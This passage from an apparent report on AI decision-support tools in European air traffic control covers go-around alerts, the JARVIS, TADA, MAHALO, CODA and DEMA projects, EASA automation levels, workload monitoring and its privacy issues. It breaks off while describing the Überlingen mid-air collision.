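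Failing to predict a go-around is harmless only if controllers do not take the absence of an alert as a sign that the aircraft will land. At Munich, 2.85 of every 1,000 approaches ended in a go-around, and the rate was still about 2.3 per 1,000 among approaches with no alert at 4 miles. Beller and colleagues therefore insist that controllers not base line-up or take-off clearances on the absence of an alert. With the spacing tool, controllers have no earlier practice to fall back on, because they use the marker for every pair of aircraft and no longer apply the old distance.

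### What the alerts changed in simulation

In *Evaluating the Operational Impact of Tactics Enabled by an AI-Based Decision Support*, Beller, Özer and colleagues (2023) tried the alerts with five controllers in a simple simulation of Munich. One aircraft was due to take off between two arrivals 5 miles apart, in cloud or poor visibility. If the second arrival went around, it did so 0.9 miles from the runway. The warning time shown below assumes its approach speed of 135 knots in still air.

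| Alert | Warning time | If the alert is correct | If the alert is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Aircraft pass 1.93 miles apart, a loss of separation | Not applicable |
| 2 miles | 29 seconds | Aircraft pass 2.07 miles apart, a loss of separation | Normal landing and take-off |
| 4 miles | 83 seconds | More than 1,000 metres of vertical separation | An aircraft that would have landed has to go around |
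| 6 miles | 136 seconds | More than 1,000 metres of vertical separation, but the departure is delayed | The departure is delayed |

The alert at 2 miles came too late, because the departing aircraft already had its take-off clearance. When the alert came at 4 miles, that aircraft was waiting on the runway. The controllers kept it there and ordered the arrival to go around, which reduced their instructions and coordination calls from six to four. When the alert came at 6 miles, they kept the departing aircraft off the runway and let the arrival continue.

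False alarms thus reduced capacity but did not cause a loss of separation. At 4 miles, a false alarm also required four controller actions instead of the three for a normal landing. Beller and colleagues expect one false alarm for every six or seven correct alerts, and leave open whether the safety benefit justifies the lost capacity. The controllers said that in good visibility, which they estimated at 75 to 80 per cent of the time at Munich, they would work as they do now and use the alert only for awareness.

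The simulation shows what controllers can do with a warning, but not how they would react to an unexpected one, because they knew beforehand whether the aircraft would go around. The researchers also programmed the alerts instead of running the model. The SafeOPS project's poster, *Risk Framework for AI-based predictions*, rates excessive confidence in the tool as highly unlikely. The simulation cannot support that rating because it contained no surprises, and the SESAR Joint Undertaking still lists overconfidence among the risks. Because few human trials were possible, *Subset Simulation Based Operational Risk Assessment of Procedures for Go-Around Handling* (Beller, Özer and colleagues, 2024) uses a computer method for estimating rare events to assess the risk of separation losses under a new procedure.

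The controllers' response at 4 miles would make the tool difficult to monitor in service. Once the controller orders a go-around, nobody can tell whether the aircraft would have landed. If controllers always responded this way, every alert would appear correct in the records, including the false alarms. Developers who trained the next version on those records would also teach it that such approaches end in go-arounds. A trial that hid the tool's predictions from controllers would measure its precision more fairly. Developers should also leave go-arounds that were ordered because of an alert out of later training data.

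## Assistants that propose instructions to the controller

After a go-around alert, the controller still has to work out what to do. In two European research projects, JARVIS and TADA, the software also proposes the instruction, such as a heading that keeps two cruising aircraft apart or a speed that brings an arrival to the runway on time. This is Level 1B as long as the controller chooses and gives the instruction. In other projects, AI takes over some of a controller's flights or, in Project Bluebird, controls a whole sector.

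### JARVIS: ranking solutions to a conflict

The JARVIS project aimed to develop digital assistants for pilots, airports and air traffic controllers. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *JARVIS* gives a total cost of €15.8 million and an end date of May 2026. The functions of the controllers' assistant include conflict resolution, short-term traffic forecasts and the correction of errors in flight plans. According to CORDIS, the assistant is meant to reach technology readiness level 4, meaning the technology works in a laboratory. ENAC (the French civil aviation university) and the manufacturer Airbus Defence and Space worked on conflict resolution in en-route airspace.

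ENAC (2025) describes a two-step method. Airbus's TESLA program predicts aircraft paths, detects conflicts and tests alternative clearances to find some that avoid the conflicts. A second program, CORA, then ranks TESLA's proposals by how well they match controllers' preferences. Only CORA learns from controllers, so an error in what it learns can put a poor solution at the top of the list but cannot add one that TESLA has rejected. An error in TESLA's predictions, such as one caused by an incorrect wind estimate, could affect every solution on the list.

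The training examples came from a simulator. In ENAC's *JARVIS (SESAR 3 Research Project)* (2024), 40 volunteers controlled medium to dense traffic "as usual" for more than 50 hours in total and dealt with about 1,500 conflicts, which is about 37 per person, or one every two minutes. Some volunteers were students, so the model learned partly from people who had not yet qualified. TESLA was also running during these sessions, but ENAC does not specify whether it displayed its own solutions. If it did, some volunteers may have picked from them, and CORA would then have learned from TESLA's solutions as well as the volunteers' own.

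In March 2025, ENAC and Airbus compared three versions of the system:

- TESLA alone
- TESLA with a ranking based on expert judgement
- TESLA with the ranking that CORA had learned from controllers

Including the ranking based on expert judgement makes this a better test than comparing controllers with and without AI. If controllers did equally well with both rankings, any benefit would come from having a ranked list rather than from the machine learning.

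The participants had en-route radar licences and more than ten years of experience. Over three days they separated traffic on a radar display and entered their clearances through it. Software simulated the pilots and the neighbouring sectors (ENAC, 2025), so the controllers had fewer calls and misunderstandings to deal with than in a real sector. This probably lowered their workload in all three versions.

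ENAC first called the session of 3 to 7 March a validation and later a dry run. It scheduled three more controllers for late March and planned another session for May. With so few people in a session, one person's style could easily explain a difference between versions. ENAC mentions new insights into usability, reliability and trust but does not report acceptance rates, workload scores or failures. CORDIS's *Wyniki projektu* lists a validation report and a human performance report for the controllers' assistant among the project's deliverables.

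The project's coordinator, Stefano Riverso, says in CORDIS's *Increasing the trustworthiness of AI in aviation* that the assistants "collaborate" with people. EASA reserves that word for Level 2B and classifies a ranked list for the controller to choose from as Level 1B.

### TADA: bringing arrivals into sequence

TADA, the Terminal Airspace Digital Assistant, is for the busy airspace around large airports, where arrivals from several directions merge into one queue. An arrival manager already calculates the order and the landing times, but the controller still has to find the headings, speeds and levels that achieve them. TADA's developers want to use records of past controller instructions to help controllers find these.

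CORDIS's *Terminal Airspace Digital Assistant* describes an assistant with three parts. The first uses data from the arrival manager and surveillance to calculate a proposed trajectory for each arrival, with waypoints, target times, speeds, altitudes and the distance left to fly. The second compares each aircraft's actual position with this trajectory and reports significant deviations. The third is a display that shows the trajectories and the reasons for choosing them, alerts, recommended actions, and when to issue each clearance.

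Timing matters because the controller has fewer options as the aircraft gets closer. Suppose an arrival with 40 nautical miles to fly at an average ground speed of 240 knots would land in 10 minutes but is due in 11. The controller can slow it to an average of 218 knots or lengthen its path by 4 miles. If nobody acts until it has 20 miles left, it has to average 200 knots from there, and with 10 miles left, 171 knots. Eventually only a longer path will work, and there may not be room for one.

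By August 2025 the project had completed one of its three validation exercises and planned to finish the other two by May 2026. The developers had not yet finished training the AI, so the first exercise seems to have tested the concept and its requirements. CORDIS's account of this period does not give the number of participants or any figures for acceptance, workload or failures.

In workshops, controllers named decision support, Level 1 of the ATM Master Plan, as the highest level of automation they would prefer for the present roles. TADA calculates one trajectory for each flight and recommends actions, which looks more like Level 2 of the same SESAR scale, because Level 1 automation only shows the options. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *TADA* also mentions an assistant that would "manage certain delegated tasks". On EASA's scale, TADA would be Level 1B if it only made recommendations,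 but Level 2 if it also managed delegated tasks.

### Copying controllers or optimising a goal

A developer can train an assistant to imitate controllers or to achieve a stated goal. For imitation, each training example pairs a traffic situation *sᵢ* with the instruction *aᵢ* that a controller gave. Training adjusts the model to maximise

log *p*(*a₁* | *s₁*) + … + log *p*(*aₙ* | *sₙ*),

where *p*(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the model gives to instruction *a* in situation *s*. The model scores well if it predicts what controllers did, whether or not that was the best solution.

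For optimisation, the developer writes down a cost, such as

*C* = *w₁* × *extra distance* + *w₂* × *number of instructions*,

and the program looks for the instruction with the lowest cost that keeps the aircraft separated. The weights *w₁* and *w₂* express how much each item matters. In one trial that the SESAR Joint Undertaking describes, the Italian service provider ENAV and the manufacturer Leonardo tested a tool whose proposals aimed to minimise the controller's workload.

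The two crossing airliners from the first section will pass 2.8 nautical miles apart if nobody intervenes. The second airliner can turn to pass behind the first. The figures below assume that it turns at once and later returns to its route at the same angle.

| Turn | Extra distance | Predicted closest distance | Closest distance if the second aircraft is 5% faster than predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
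| 5 degrees | 0.5 miles | 6.7 miles | 4.7 miles |
| 10 degrees | 2.0 miles | 10.5 miles | 8.7 miles |

A program that minimises distance while keeping the predicted gap above 5 miles would choose the 5-degree turn, whereas a model trained on controllers who like wide margins would propose the 10-degree turn. The smaller turn saves 1.5 miles, or 12 seconds of flight, but leads to a loss of separation if the predicted speed is wrong by 22 knots. The controllers' preference for wide margins is therefore partly a sensible protection against bad forecasts. A developer could give the optimiser the same protection by requiring a larger margin, but someone first has to recognise that it is needed. If the forecast is reliable, however, the model trained on controllers wastes fuel on every crossing.

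Imitation also requires controllers to be reasonably consistent. Suppose controllers resolve a conflict with a 10-degree left turn half the time and a 10-degree right turn the other half. A model that minimises the squared error of the heading would propose the average, which is to fly straight on into the conflict. A model that predicts the most common class of turn avoids this, but it can match no more than half of the controllers' choices. The records also rarely explain an instruction. A controller may have avoided a left turn because of a military exercise missing from the data, and the model would learn to avoid left turns even when there is no exercise.

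JARVIS combines the two approaches, since TESLA calculates the solutions and CORA learns which of them controllers prefer. TADA is harder to classify because its developers start from historical instructions but are building a reinforcement-learning agent, which normally learns to maximise a score. They could include similarity to past instructions in the score, or use those instructions only to give the agent a starting point. In the second case, its advice could become very different from what controllers are used to.

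### Does familiar or explained advice win acceptance?

An experiment from the MAHALO project tested both ideas. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues report on simulations with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, of whom they analysed 32. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts alone, in six scenarios repeated six times. Four to six weeks later, the controllers supervised an automated agent that handled routine tasks and proposed a heading for each conflict. The proposals came in three kinds:

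- **Personal advice** matched the controller's own earlier solutions.
- **Group advice** matched what the controllers as a group tended to do.
- **Optimised advice** ignored their preferences and aimed to avoid a loss of separation with little deviation from the route.

The researchers combined each kind with three amounts of explanation. The simplest display showed only a line for the proposed heading. The second added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict, and the third also included text giving the distance at which the aircraft would pass. Controllers could accept the heading, adjust it or change the solution.

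| Simulation and crossing angle | Usually accepted as given | Often changed |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68 degrees | Optimised | Personal, group |
| Italy, 134 degrees | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Sweden, 68 degrees | Personal | Optimised, group |
| Sweden, 134 degrees | Personal, group | Optimised |

Personal advice did well in Sweden, but Italian controllers preferred the optimised advice at the smaller crossing angle and rated it as closer to what they would have done themselves. Westin and colleagues suggest two reasons. They had too little data to train a model for each person, so they built the personal advice from patterns in six solutions per scenario, and most controllers had varied their solutions. The optimised advice also differed between the countries, because the researchers had given the learning program different options. In Italy it came early,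 with a turn of about 15 degrees and a passing distance of about 7 miles. In Sweden it came more than a minute later and aimed for about 10.5 miles.

The paper's conclusion that personalisation makes advice more acceptable is stronger than these results justify. An earlier experiment, MUFASA, supports the idea better. Westin and colleagues report that its 16 controllers accepted disguised replays of their own past solutions more often than other advice, and responded to them faster. A replay exactly reproduces one real decision, whereas the MAHALO team had to guess what each controller would usually do. Familiar advice may therefore help, but be hard to produce from the amount of data one person can provide.

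Explanations did not raise acceptance overall, and may have lowered it. Controllers who could see the intended passing distance could compare it with the distance they preferred. In Italy, at the larger angle and with the fullest explanation, the half of controllers whose usual margins were closest to the optimised advice changed its passing distance by a median of zero, while the other half changed it by a median of 2.57 miles. The explanation helped controllers judge whether they agreed with the advice, which is arguably more useful than persuading them to accept it.

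TAPAS, a project on flow management, reached a more favourable conclusion. The SESAR Joint Undertaking reports that the project's results helped confirm explainability as a key element of trust and acceptance. Flow managers work hours ahead and have time to study an explanation, so the finding may not apply to a controller with several conflicts to solve.

The MAHALO acceptance figures also depend on which responses the interface allowed. Only the Swedish version let controllers reject a proposal and work with the other aircraft. Controllers in Italy had to modify the proposal instead, so they could not show that they disagreed with the choice of aircraft.

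### One heading change, three ways to send it

The AI level depends on how the proposed heading reaches the pilot. The 5-degree turn from the crossing example could reach the pilot in three ways.

| What happens to the proposal | EASA level | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The screen displays it, and the controller speaks it to the pilot | 1B | None of substance |
| The controller clicks once, and the system sends it by data link | 2A | Whether sending counts as a task of the AI |
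| The system sends it unless the controller vetoes it within ten seconds | At least 2A | Whether the controller can really check it |

As with the approved turn in the first section, 2A is the better classification for the one-click version, although the wording of Issue 02 leaves room to argue for 1B. Many controllers already compose data-link messages with a mouse. If the first click only filled in the usual message form and the controller had to press "send" separately, 1B would be a reasonable classification, because the controller would carry out the action using a value supplied by the AI. However, the second click could soon become a reflex.

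In the MAHALO simulator, controllers accepted a heading by clicking a button marked "EXECUTE", with no radio call. The agent also accepted flights, handed them over and issued routine climb and descent clearances by itself. EASA grades a product by its highest capability, so an operational product whose AI did all this would be Level 2 overall, even if its conflict advice alone were Level 1B.

With the ten-second veto, the AI's decision takes effect without the controller's approval. Formally, this can still be 2A, because the controller can check and override every decision. But the controller may spend the ten seconds listening to a readback from another aircraft, and the system would treat the lack of a veto as approval. The log would look the same whether the controller had agreed with the turn or never seen it.

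If the window is too short for the controller to check the instruction properly, the controller no longer has the full authority that 2A requires. EASA advises assuming the higher level in case of doubt, which points to 2B. But a timer does not provide the shared picture and changeable tasks of 2B. EASA's definitions therefore do not exactly fit a system with fixed tasks and a mostly nominal override.

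This conflict doesn't require such a short window, because the aircraft are eight minutes from their closest point and each covers only 1.25 miles in ten seconds. The designer could allow a minute, or make unanswered proposals lapse by default. Under the second option, the system would send nothing without a click, which would remove the doubt about 2B.

### When the advice is wrong

None of the three kinds of advice in the MAHALO experiment was designed to be wrong, and ENAC mentions no deliberate errors in the JARVIS sessions. High acceptance in such trials shows that controllers like the advice, but not whether they would stop a bad instruction. The MUFASA result gives some cause for concern, because faster responses to familiar advice could mean that controllers check it less. The mistakes of a system that imitates controllers are also likely to look like something a controller would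 do, while an optimiser's mistakes may look odd enough to be noticed.

A more accurate assistant can let more bad instructions through, because controllers who come to trust it may catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose an assistant is wrong in 1 per cent of conflicts and controllers catch 90 per cent of its errors. In 10,000 conflicts, ten bad instructions get through. If an improved version is wrong in only 0.2 per cent of conflicts but controllers catch only 40 per cent of its errors, 12 get through. A safety assessment that kept the old catch rate would predict two. *Challenges and new Directions for the Certification of AI and Advanced Automation* (Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues) notes that fault trees, a common method for combining such probabilities, cannot handle dependencies well enough to analyse human performance.

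Some direct evidence on such assistants comes from cockpits. *Digital Assistant in Aviation* (Causse, Imbert and colleagues, 2025) reviews HARVIS, an assistant that advises pilots when to go around. In a simulator test with seven professional pilots, it made their decisions more accurate and timely, and they trusted it more when it explained its reasoning. The study also identified complacency as a potential risk, but seven pilots are too few to estimate how often it would occur. A controller who watches many flights at once may also have less time than a pilot to question each proposal.

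One way to reduce over-reliance is to have controllers look for a solution before they see the program's. EUROCONTROL (2003) planned to test this with an earlier Conflict Resolution Assistant, also called CORA. In its user-driven design, the screen showed the conflict, and the program displayed its ranked list of solutions only on request. EUROCONTROL also wanted to compare this design with an automatic and a collaborative one, and to test showing conflicts 5, 10 or 15 minutes ahead. The user-driven design keeps the controller's judgement independent but saves the least work of the three, and a busy controller may request the list every time without looking for a solution first.

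An assistant can also check decisions instead of proposing them. The Cognitive Shadow, another cockpit system in the review by Causse and colleagues, learns how a pilot usually decides and notifies the pilot when a choice differs from its prediction. In air traffic control, a similar program could let the controller choose a heading and warn only if it differed from the program's prediction. The controller would then never see a wrong proposal before forming an opinion. However, a program that had learned from the same controller would also have learned that person's bad habits and would not warn about them.

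Another option is to advise the planning controller, who has more time. SafeTeam's *Human factors design principles for an en-route digital assistant* (2023) describes one such assistant, DataBeacon's Victor5. It can show possible solutions before the situation becomes urgent, on a screen separate from the main control system, and a human has to approve any solution. The planning controller can then discuss it with the executive controller, who might notice a mistake, but single-controller operations would remove this second check.

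SafeTeam also warns that controllers could lose skills, and that failures or cyberattacks could force them to return to manual work. A controller who has spent years choosing from a list would then have to devise every solution alone, possibly in heavy traffic. Regular simulator sessions without the assistant would maintain that skill. Sessions with a few deliberately wrong proposals would measure how often controllers catch them, which the safety assessment needs to know.

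## Assistants that take over flights when workload rises

CODA (Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant), a SESAR research project that ran from September 2023 to February 2026, aimed to take work away from controllers when they had too much of it. Its software forecasts the traffic, estimates how well the controller is coping, and moves tasks or whole flights to an AI. A ranked list of headings, by contrast, saves the controller some thinking but leaves them in charge of every flight. In Sweden, Linköping University and the service provider LFV have tried a simpler assistant called DEMA, which takes on particular tasks and reports back. Both assistants are at an early stage. CODA aimed for technology readiness level 2, a formulated concept, which is two levels below JARVIS's target.

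### Estimating the work and the strain

CODA first counts the aircraft in the sector, the expected entries and exits, and the converging flights, and turns these counts into a traffic index. A machine-learning model then predicts the controller's next tasks from the traffic and the airspace, according to CORDIS's *COntroller adaptive Digital Assistant*. These tasks include answering the first call from an arriving flight, changing a transponder code and coordinating with the next sector. CODA combines the predicted tasks with those already waiting to produce a task index.

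The third index describes the controller's state. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) lists possible inputs: signals from the brain (EEG), heart, eyes and skin, the voice, and the way the controller uses the workstation. In EEG studies, harder mental work typically strengthens theta waves (about 4 to 8 cycles per second) at the front of the head and weakens alpha waves (about 8 to 12) further back. Software uses such patterns to estimate workload, stress, fatigue and vigilance, then combines the estimates into one value for how much support the controller needs (low, medium or high), with a confidence figure.

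CODA should act before traffic peaks, but sensors measure only the controller's current state. The project therefore also developed a psychological model to predict the controller's mental state. *A Cognitive Predictive Model of Air Traffic Controller's Mental States* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, describes the model. The SESAR JU expected the sensor readings to serve also as a check on its predictions.

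### From three indices to a transfer

Each index has a current value *X*_c and a predicted value *X*_p, from 1 (low) to 3 (high). CODA combines them into a score,

*S* = *w*_c × *X*_c + *w*_p × *X*_p,

where the two weights add up to 1. The highest of the three scores determines which mode CODA uses:

- **Manual:** CODA monitors and informs, and the controller allocates all tasks.
- **Proactive-Light:** CODA recommends taking over a task, and the controller has to approve.
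- **Proactive-Strong:** CODA takes over a task and notifies the controller, who can veto the transfer.

Suppose both weights are 0.5, and the thresholds are 2 for Proactive-Light and 2.5 for Proactive-Strong. Traffic is medium now but will soon be high, so it scores 2.5. The task index will rise from low to medium, so it scores 1.5. The controller is relaxed and should remain so, which scores 1. Because the highest score is 2.5, CODA can enter Proactive-Strong and take tasks from a relaxed controller. The published rule requires a reliable estimate of the controller's state for this mode, but the estimate need not indicate any strain.

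The same rule would let a controller's stress trigger Proactive-Strong in an almost empty sector. Veyrié and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that the controller's mental state should support such a step only when traffic or tasks also indicate demand. The formula would need an extra condition to enforce this.

To avoid switching back and forth, CODA increases its involvement only after a score has stayed above the threshold for a set time, and reduces it only after the score falls below a lower threshold. The team also developed a decision tree to help review the policy. Six values with three settings each give 3⁶ = 729 combinations, but a tree with four levels of questions reduces them to at most 16 rules, few enough for a safety assessor to read.

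### Which tasks controllers would give up

Veyrié and colleagues let CODA perform only support tasks that have no direct effect on separation and that the controller can see, interrupt and reverse. A task's purpose determines whether it qualifies.

| Work | CODA may help | The controller keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder code | Routine change | Abnormal situation |
| Speed change | To smooth the traffic flow | To keep aircraft apart |
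| Direct route | To shorten a flight that has no conflict | To solve or avoid a conflict |
| Coordination with the next sector | Reminders and preparation | Unresolved negotiation |
| Conflicts and emergencies | Never | Always |

The project team drew these boundaries with help from three workshops at ENAC in 2023 and 2024. The participants were eight controllers, all instructors with more than 15 years' experience, three student controllers and two engineering students. In the last workshop, two controllers helped sort the tasks into critical, not critical and dependent on context. The list therefore reflects the judgment of a few experts at one school, and a service provider would still need a safety assessment.

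The list would also be difficult to apply, because software can detect a conflict more easily than it can detect what a controller intends. A controller may be delaying a routine instruction to keep sequencing options open, or waiting for a pilot's readback, while CODA might detect only an overdue task. Veyrié and colleagues expect the controller to veto or take back the task in such cases, but this requires attention just when CODA has calculated that the controller has little to spare.

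The first design gave the controller five seconds to veto, which the workshop participants called much too short. They suggested 10 or 15 seconds. They also wanted to be able to take a task back until CODA had started it, and to see mode changes about five minutes ahead. Once CODA has carried out a task, taking it back does not undo it, so the controller has to correct any mistake in the normal way.

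### Four controllers in Madrid

The final trial went beyond these rules by testing the transfer of whole flights. Bonelli (2025), in *Human-Machine Performance Envelope*, attributes this to technical constraints. Four members of the international controllers' federation IFATCA took part from 17 to 21 March 2025. They used a realistic workstation and spoke to people playing the pilots. A yellow circle marked each flight the AI was handling.

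At the low autonomy setting, the controller approved each transfer. At the high setting, CODA assigned selected flights to the AI automatically, and the controller could take them back. The team tested three traffic patterns: a gradual increase, a gradual decrease, and two sudden peaks with medium traffic between them. It recorded physiological signals, questionnaire answers about trust and acceptance, and logs of trajectories and clearances.

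| Subject | Result reported by Bonelli |
|---|---|
| Mental workload | No significant change |
| Stress and fatigue | Reduced |
| Vigilance and situation awareness | Improved |
| Safety | Maintained in normal conditions, with fewer conflicts at peaks |
| Operational efficiency | Slightly improved |
| Number of flights handled and cost efficiency | No measurable improvement |
| Predictions of workload and fatigue | Reasonably close to expectations |
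| Predictions of stress and vigilance | Less accurate, and too static |

Bonelli names accurate trust as one of three keys to good teamwork between controllers and AI, but does not report trust separately. The controllers found the allocation of flights logical, but the display still needed work.

The workload result matters most because the project's purpose was to relieve busy controllers. Bonelli attributes the lack of change in workload to the time needed to learn the system and the need to monitor the AI's aircraft. CODA's announcement of the final results is more positive and mentions an improvement in workload, perhaps because it also covers an earlier workshop and a smaller simulation.

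Four controllers are too few to show whether CODA affects workload. If CODA had no effect and each controller's workload was equally likely to rise or fall, all four would still change in the same direction one time in eight. A test this small could also easily have missed a real benefit. The other results are just as uncertain because Bonelli gives no figures for their size.

The reduction in conflicts is also hard to attribute to CODA. The project developed the rules for transferring work, but the AI tools that would do the work were outside its scope. If the AI in the simulation handled its flights well, giving it a fixed share of the traffic might have prevented as many conflicts as adapting the share to the controller's state. Veyrié and colleagues recommend comparing CODA with fixed modes, which would separate the effect of adapting the share from the effect of the AI handling flights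 well.

### What Swedish controllers would delegate

DEMA's developers expected Sweden to have more traffic and too few controllers. *Digital Assistant Concept for Enroute Air Traffic Management* (Lundberg, Klang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator session in which two controllers tried two prototypes. The researchers then developed a third with a small group of air traffic control experts in a workshop the same day.

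In the first prototype, DEMA coordinated a route near the sector boundary. The controllers considered this workable, although the display gave them too much detail about traffic in another sector. In the second prototype, DEMA requested control of one flight that conflicted with three others. The controllers saw this as a problem because any of the other aircraft could request a new route and disrupt DEMA's plan, and they did not know how DEMA would respond. They also feared losing their skills if DEMA handled most conflicts and returned only the difficult ones.

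The third prototype had a more limited task. A restricted area can prevent a flight from Norway to Poland from taking a direct route across Sweden for up to 30 minutes. DEMA monitors the flight, notifies the controller when the direct route is clear of the area, and opens the existing tool for checking conflicts. The controller then needs about ten seconds to check that no other aircraft is in the way. Without DEMA, a controller who checked for ten seconds every three minutes would spend 100 seconds over half an hour.

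The controllers trusted DEMA to check for the restricted area but not for conflicts. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that this trust came from the two existing tools DEMA used, or that the controllers were more cautious about safety than about saving fuel. Another possible reason is that restricted areas do not move, while other aircraft can change course after the check.

The workshop was too small to show how common these views are, and Lundberg and colleagues report no workload measurements. The first two prototypes also had the weakness of a timed veto, because DEMA took a default action if the controller did not respond in time.

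### Cooperation or collaboration?

Both projects aimed for Level 2 because the AI would do some of the work itself. In *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues (2024) interpret Level 2A as an agent that completes tasks when the operator asks, and Level 2B as one that can also take the initiative and negotiate.

By that interpretation, DEMA's route monitoring is at most 2A, since the controller orders it and the division of work stays the same. Level 1 arguably fits better, because DEMA only monitors, reports and opens a tool, while the controller decides on the new route and gives the clearance. Lundberg and colleagues describe no machine learning in this prototype, and if DEMA contains none, EASA's scale does not apply to it.

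CODA is closer to 2B because the division of tasks changes during the work. A developer could argue that Proactive-Light is 2A, since the controller approves each change, but CODA makes the change itself in Proactive-Strong, so a product with all three modes would be 2B overall. Veyrié and colleagues describe CODA as an early exploration, not a mature 2B system. It also lacks much of the shared picture that 2B requires, because the sensors may show that a controller is under strain but not which flights are causing it or what the controller plans to do about them.

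CODA would get the same grade whether it took over support tasks or whole flights, but the possible harm would be very different. A forgotten transponder code is usually easy to correct, whereas an AI that handles a whole flight may have to keep that flight separated from other aircraft, which could require a SWAL above the limit in Issue 02.

### When the workload estimate is wrong

Physiological signals are ambiguous. Fatigue can raise the heart rate, but so can many other things, and studies disagree about how some mental states affect these signals. As with go-around alerts, false alarms can outnumber correct ones if overload is rare. Suppose a controller is overloaded for 50 minutes out of 1,000, and the software detects 90 per cent of those minutes but also flags 10 per cent of the others. It would flag 45 minutes correctly and 95 wrongly.

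A correct estimate can also come too late. Suppose a traffic peak lasts six minutes. If the strain takes two minutes to appear in the signals, the score has to stay high for another minute, and the veto period lasts 15 seconds, the transfer takes effect more than three minutes into the peak. The controller then has to read a notification, check which flight is affected and revise a plan at the busiest time. Good predictions would avoid the delay, but the stress and vigilance predictions in the Madrid trial changed too little to follow events closely.

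Veyrié and colleagues guard against poor estimates by blocking Proactive-Strong when confidence is low. This helps when an electrode is loose, but not when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong estimate, as it might if it classified the effects of a cold as fatigue. But if the signal fails during a peak, the safeguard drops CODA from Proactive-Strong to Proactive-Light, and the controller suddenly has to approve each transfer. Taken literally, the published rules would then return CODA to Manual because the estimate is missing, even if traffic is still heavy.

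Too little work can be as harmful as too much. A drowsy controller in a quiet sector may get the same high value for support need as an overloaded one in a busy sector. Taking tasks away helps the overloaded controller but gives the drowsy one even less to do. CODA would need to treat the two cases differently, perhaps by alerting the supervisor when a controller becomes drowsy.

A safer design might transfer work only before a predicted peak, while the controller still has time to review the change. During the peak, CODA would not change the allocation unless the controller asked for help. This fits the controllers' wish for about five minutes' notice and relies more on traffic forecasts than on brain signals. However, it would offer no automatic help with an unexpected peak.

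### Losing track of a flight

Delegating a flight saves the most work if the controller stops thinking about it, but the controller then knows less about it when it returns to their control. Suppose a controller has 15 flights and spends 60 seconds on each, or 900 seconds in total, and the AI takes over five. If the controller ignores those five, the saving is 300 seconds, or a third. If monitoring each one takes 40 seconds, the saving falls to 100 seconds, or 11 per cent. Monitoring the AI's flights could therefore explain much of the disappointing workload result in Madrid.

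The AI's flights are even harder for the controller to ignore because separation always concerns pairs of aircraft. Fifteen flights form 105 pairs. After the AI takes over five flights, it has both aircraft in 10 pairs, the controller has both in 45, and each has one aircraft in the other 50. Giving away a third of the flights frees the controller from less than a tenth of the pairs. The aircraft in most pairs never come close to each other, but someone has to be responsible for each mixed pair that does. The Swedish controllers had the same concern about giving DEMA only one of the flights in a conflict.

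As one solution, Bonelli mentions letting the AI handle flights that cross the sector without affecting other traffic. These are the safest to delegate but also need the least work, so the benefit would be small. A flight also may not remain isolated. If it has to avoid a thunderstorm, it could turn towards an aircraft under the controller, who would then have to take the flight back or coordinate with the AI.

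Taking a flight back also takes time. If the controller needs 20 seconds to check the position, clearance and route of each flight, taking back all five takes 100 seconds. An aircraft flying at 450 knots covers 12.5 nautical miles in that time. The yellow circle shows who is handling a flight, but not what the AI has told the pilot or plans to do next. The workshop participants wanted a CODA symbol next to any value that CODA had changed, which would at least show the controller where to look first.

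A trial could measure this loss of awareness by pausing the simulation and asking controllers for the level, route and latest clearance of flights the AI is handling, then comparing their answers with those for their own flights. Questionnaires are less reliable because people may not know what they have missed.

### Brain and heart signals at work

CODA's concept depends on assessing controllers' mental states in real time, and its *Operational services and environment description (OSED)* (2024) assumes that this is permitted. The project had data management plans, which CORDIS describes as covering ethics procedures and what data the researchers would collect, share and preserve. Such plans protect volunteers in a study, who can normally leave it, but an employee who refuses to wear the sensors might worry about losing shifts or being thought unfit.

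This makes consent a weak basis for everyday use. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires consent to be freely given, which is doubtful when the employer is asking. It also sets stricter conditions for health data, which could include signals that reveal fatigue or stress. The AI Act bans AI that infers emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. It does not treat fatigue as an emotion but is less clear about stress. A service provider would therefore probably have to rely on the safety exception and show that the monitoring improves safety, which the Madrid trial is too small to do.

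Because CODA's mental-state index is optional, a controller could decline the sensors and still use Manual and Proactive-Light, with traffic and tasks as the only triggers. For this to be a real choice, the employer would have to accept it as a normal way of working and not count it against anyone.

Deleting the raw signals would still leave a privacy problem, because Veyrié and colleagues want CODA to log which index caused each change of mode so that safety assessors can review it. Anyone with several months of this log could see how often each controller seemed tired or stressed. Some workshop participants suggested alerting the supervisor to fatigue or overload, which could prevent an accident but would reveal the controller's condition to a manager. A service provider could limit the alert to a request for a break, store the reasons for mode changes separately from names, and ban the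 use of these alerts and reasons in performance reviews. Investigators might still need the full record after an accident, so before controllers put on the sensors, they should know who can open it and when.

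## What accidents show about one controller doing the work of two

CODA would use software to relieve a busy controller, which in a fully staffed sector is the job of the planning controller at the next desk. Two mid-air collisions happened while one controller was doing work normally meant for two. Neither involved AI, but both investigations covered staffing in detail, so they give some idea of what a replacement for the second controller would have to do.

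### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

A Tupolev Tu-154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 freighter near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 69 people on the Tupolev and the freighter's two pilots. The control centre in Zurich was responsible for both flights because Germany had delegated that airspace to Switzerland. The account below comes from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's federal air accident investigation agency.

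Zurich ran all its airspace as one sector at night. It had once rostered three controllers so that one could rest while two worked. When staff shortages cut the roster to two, one of them still left for a long rest as soon as traffic fell, and the other worked alone. The practice was unofficial, but management knew about it and tolerated it for years.

On the night of the accident, the remaining controller did the work of both the executive and the planning controller. He also handled approaches to Friedrichshafen airport and took on some duties of the supervisor and the technical system manager, whose shifts he believed had ended. An assistant helped with routine coordination but was not qualified to control traffic.

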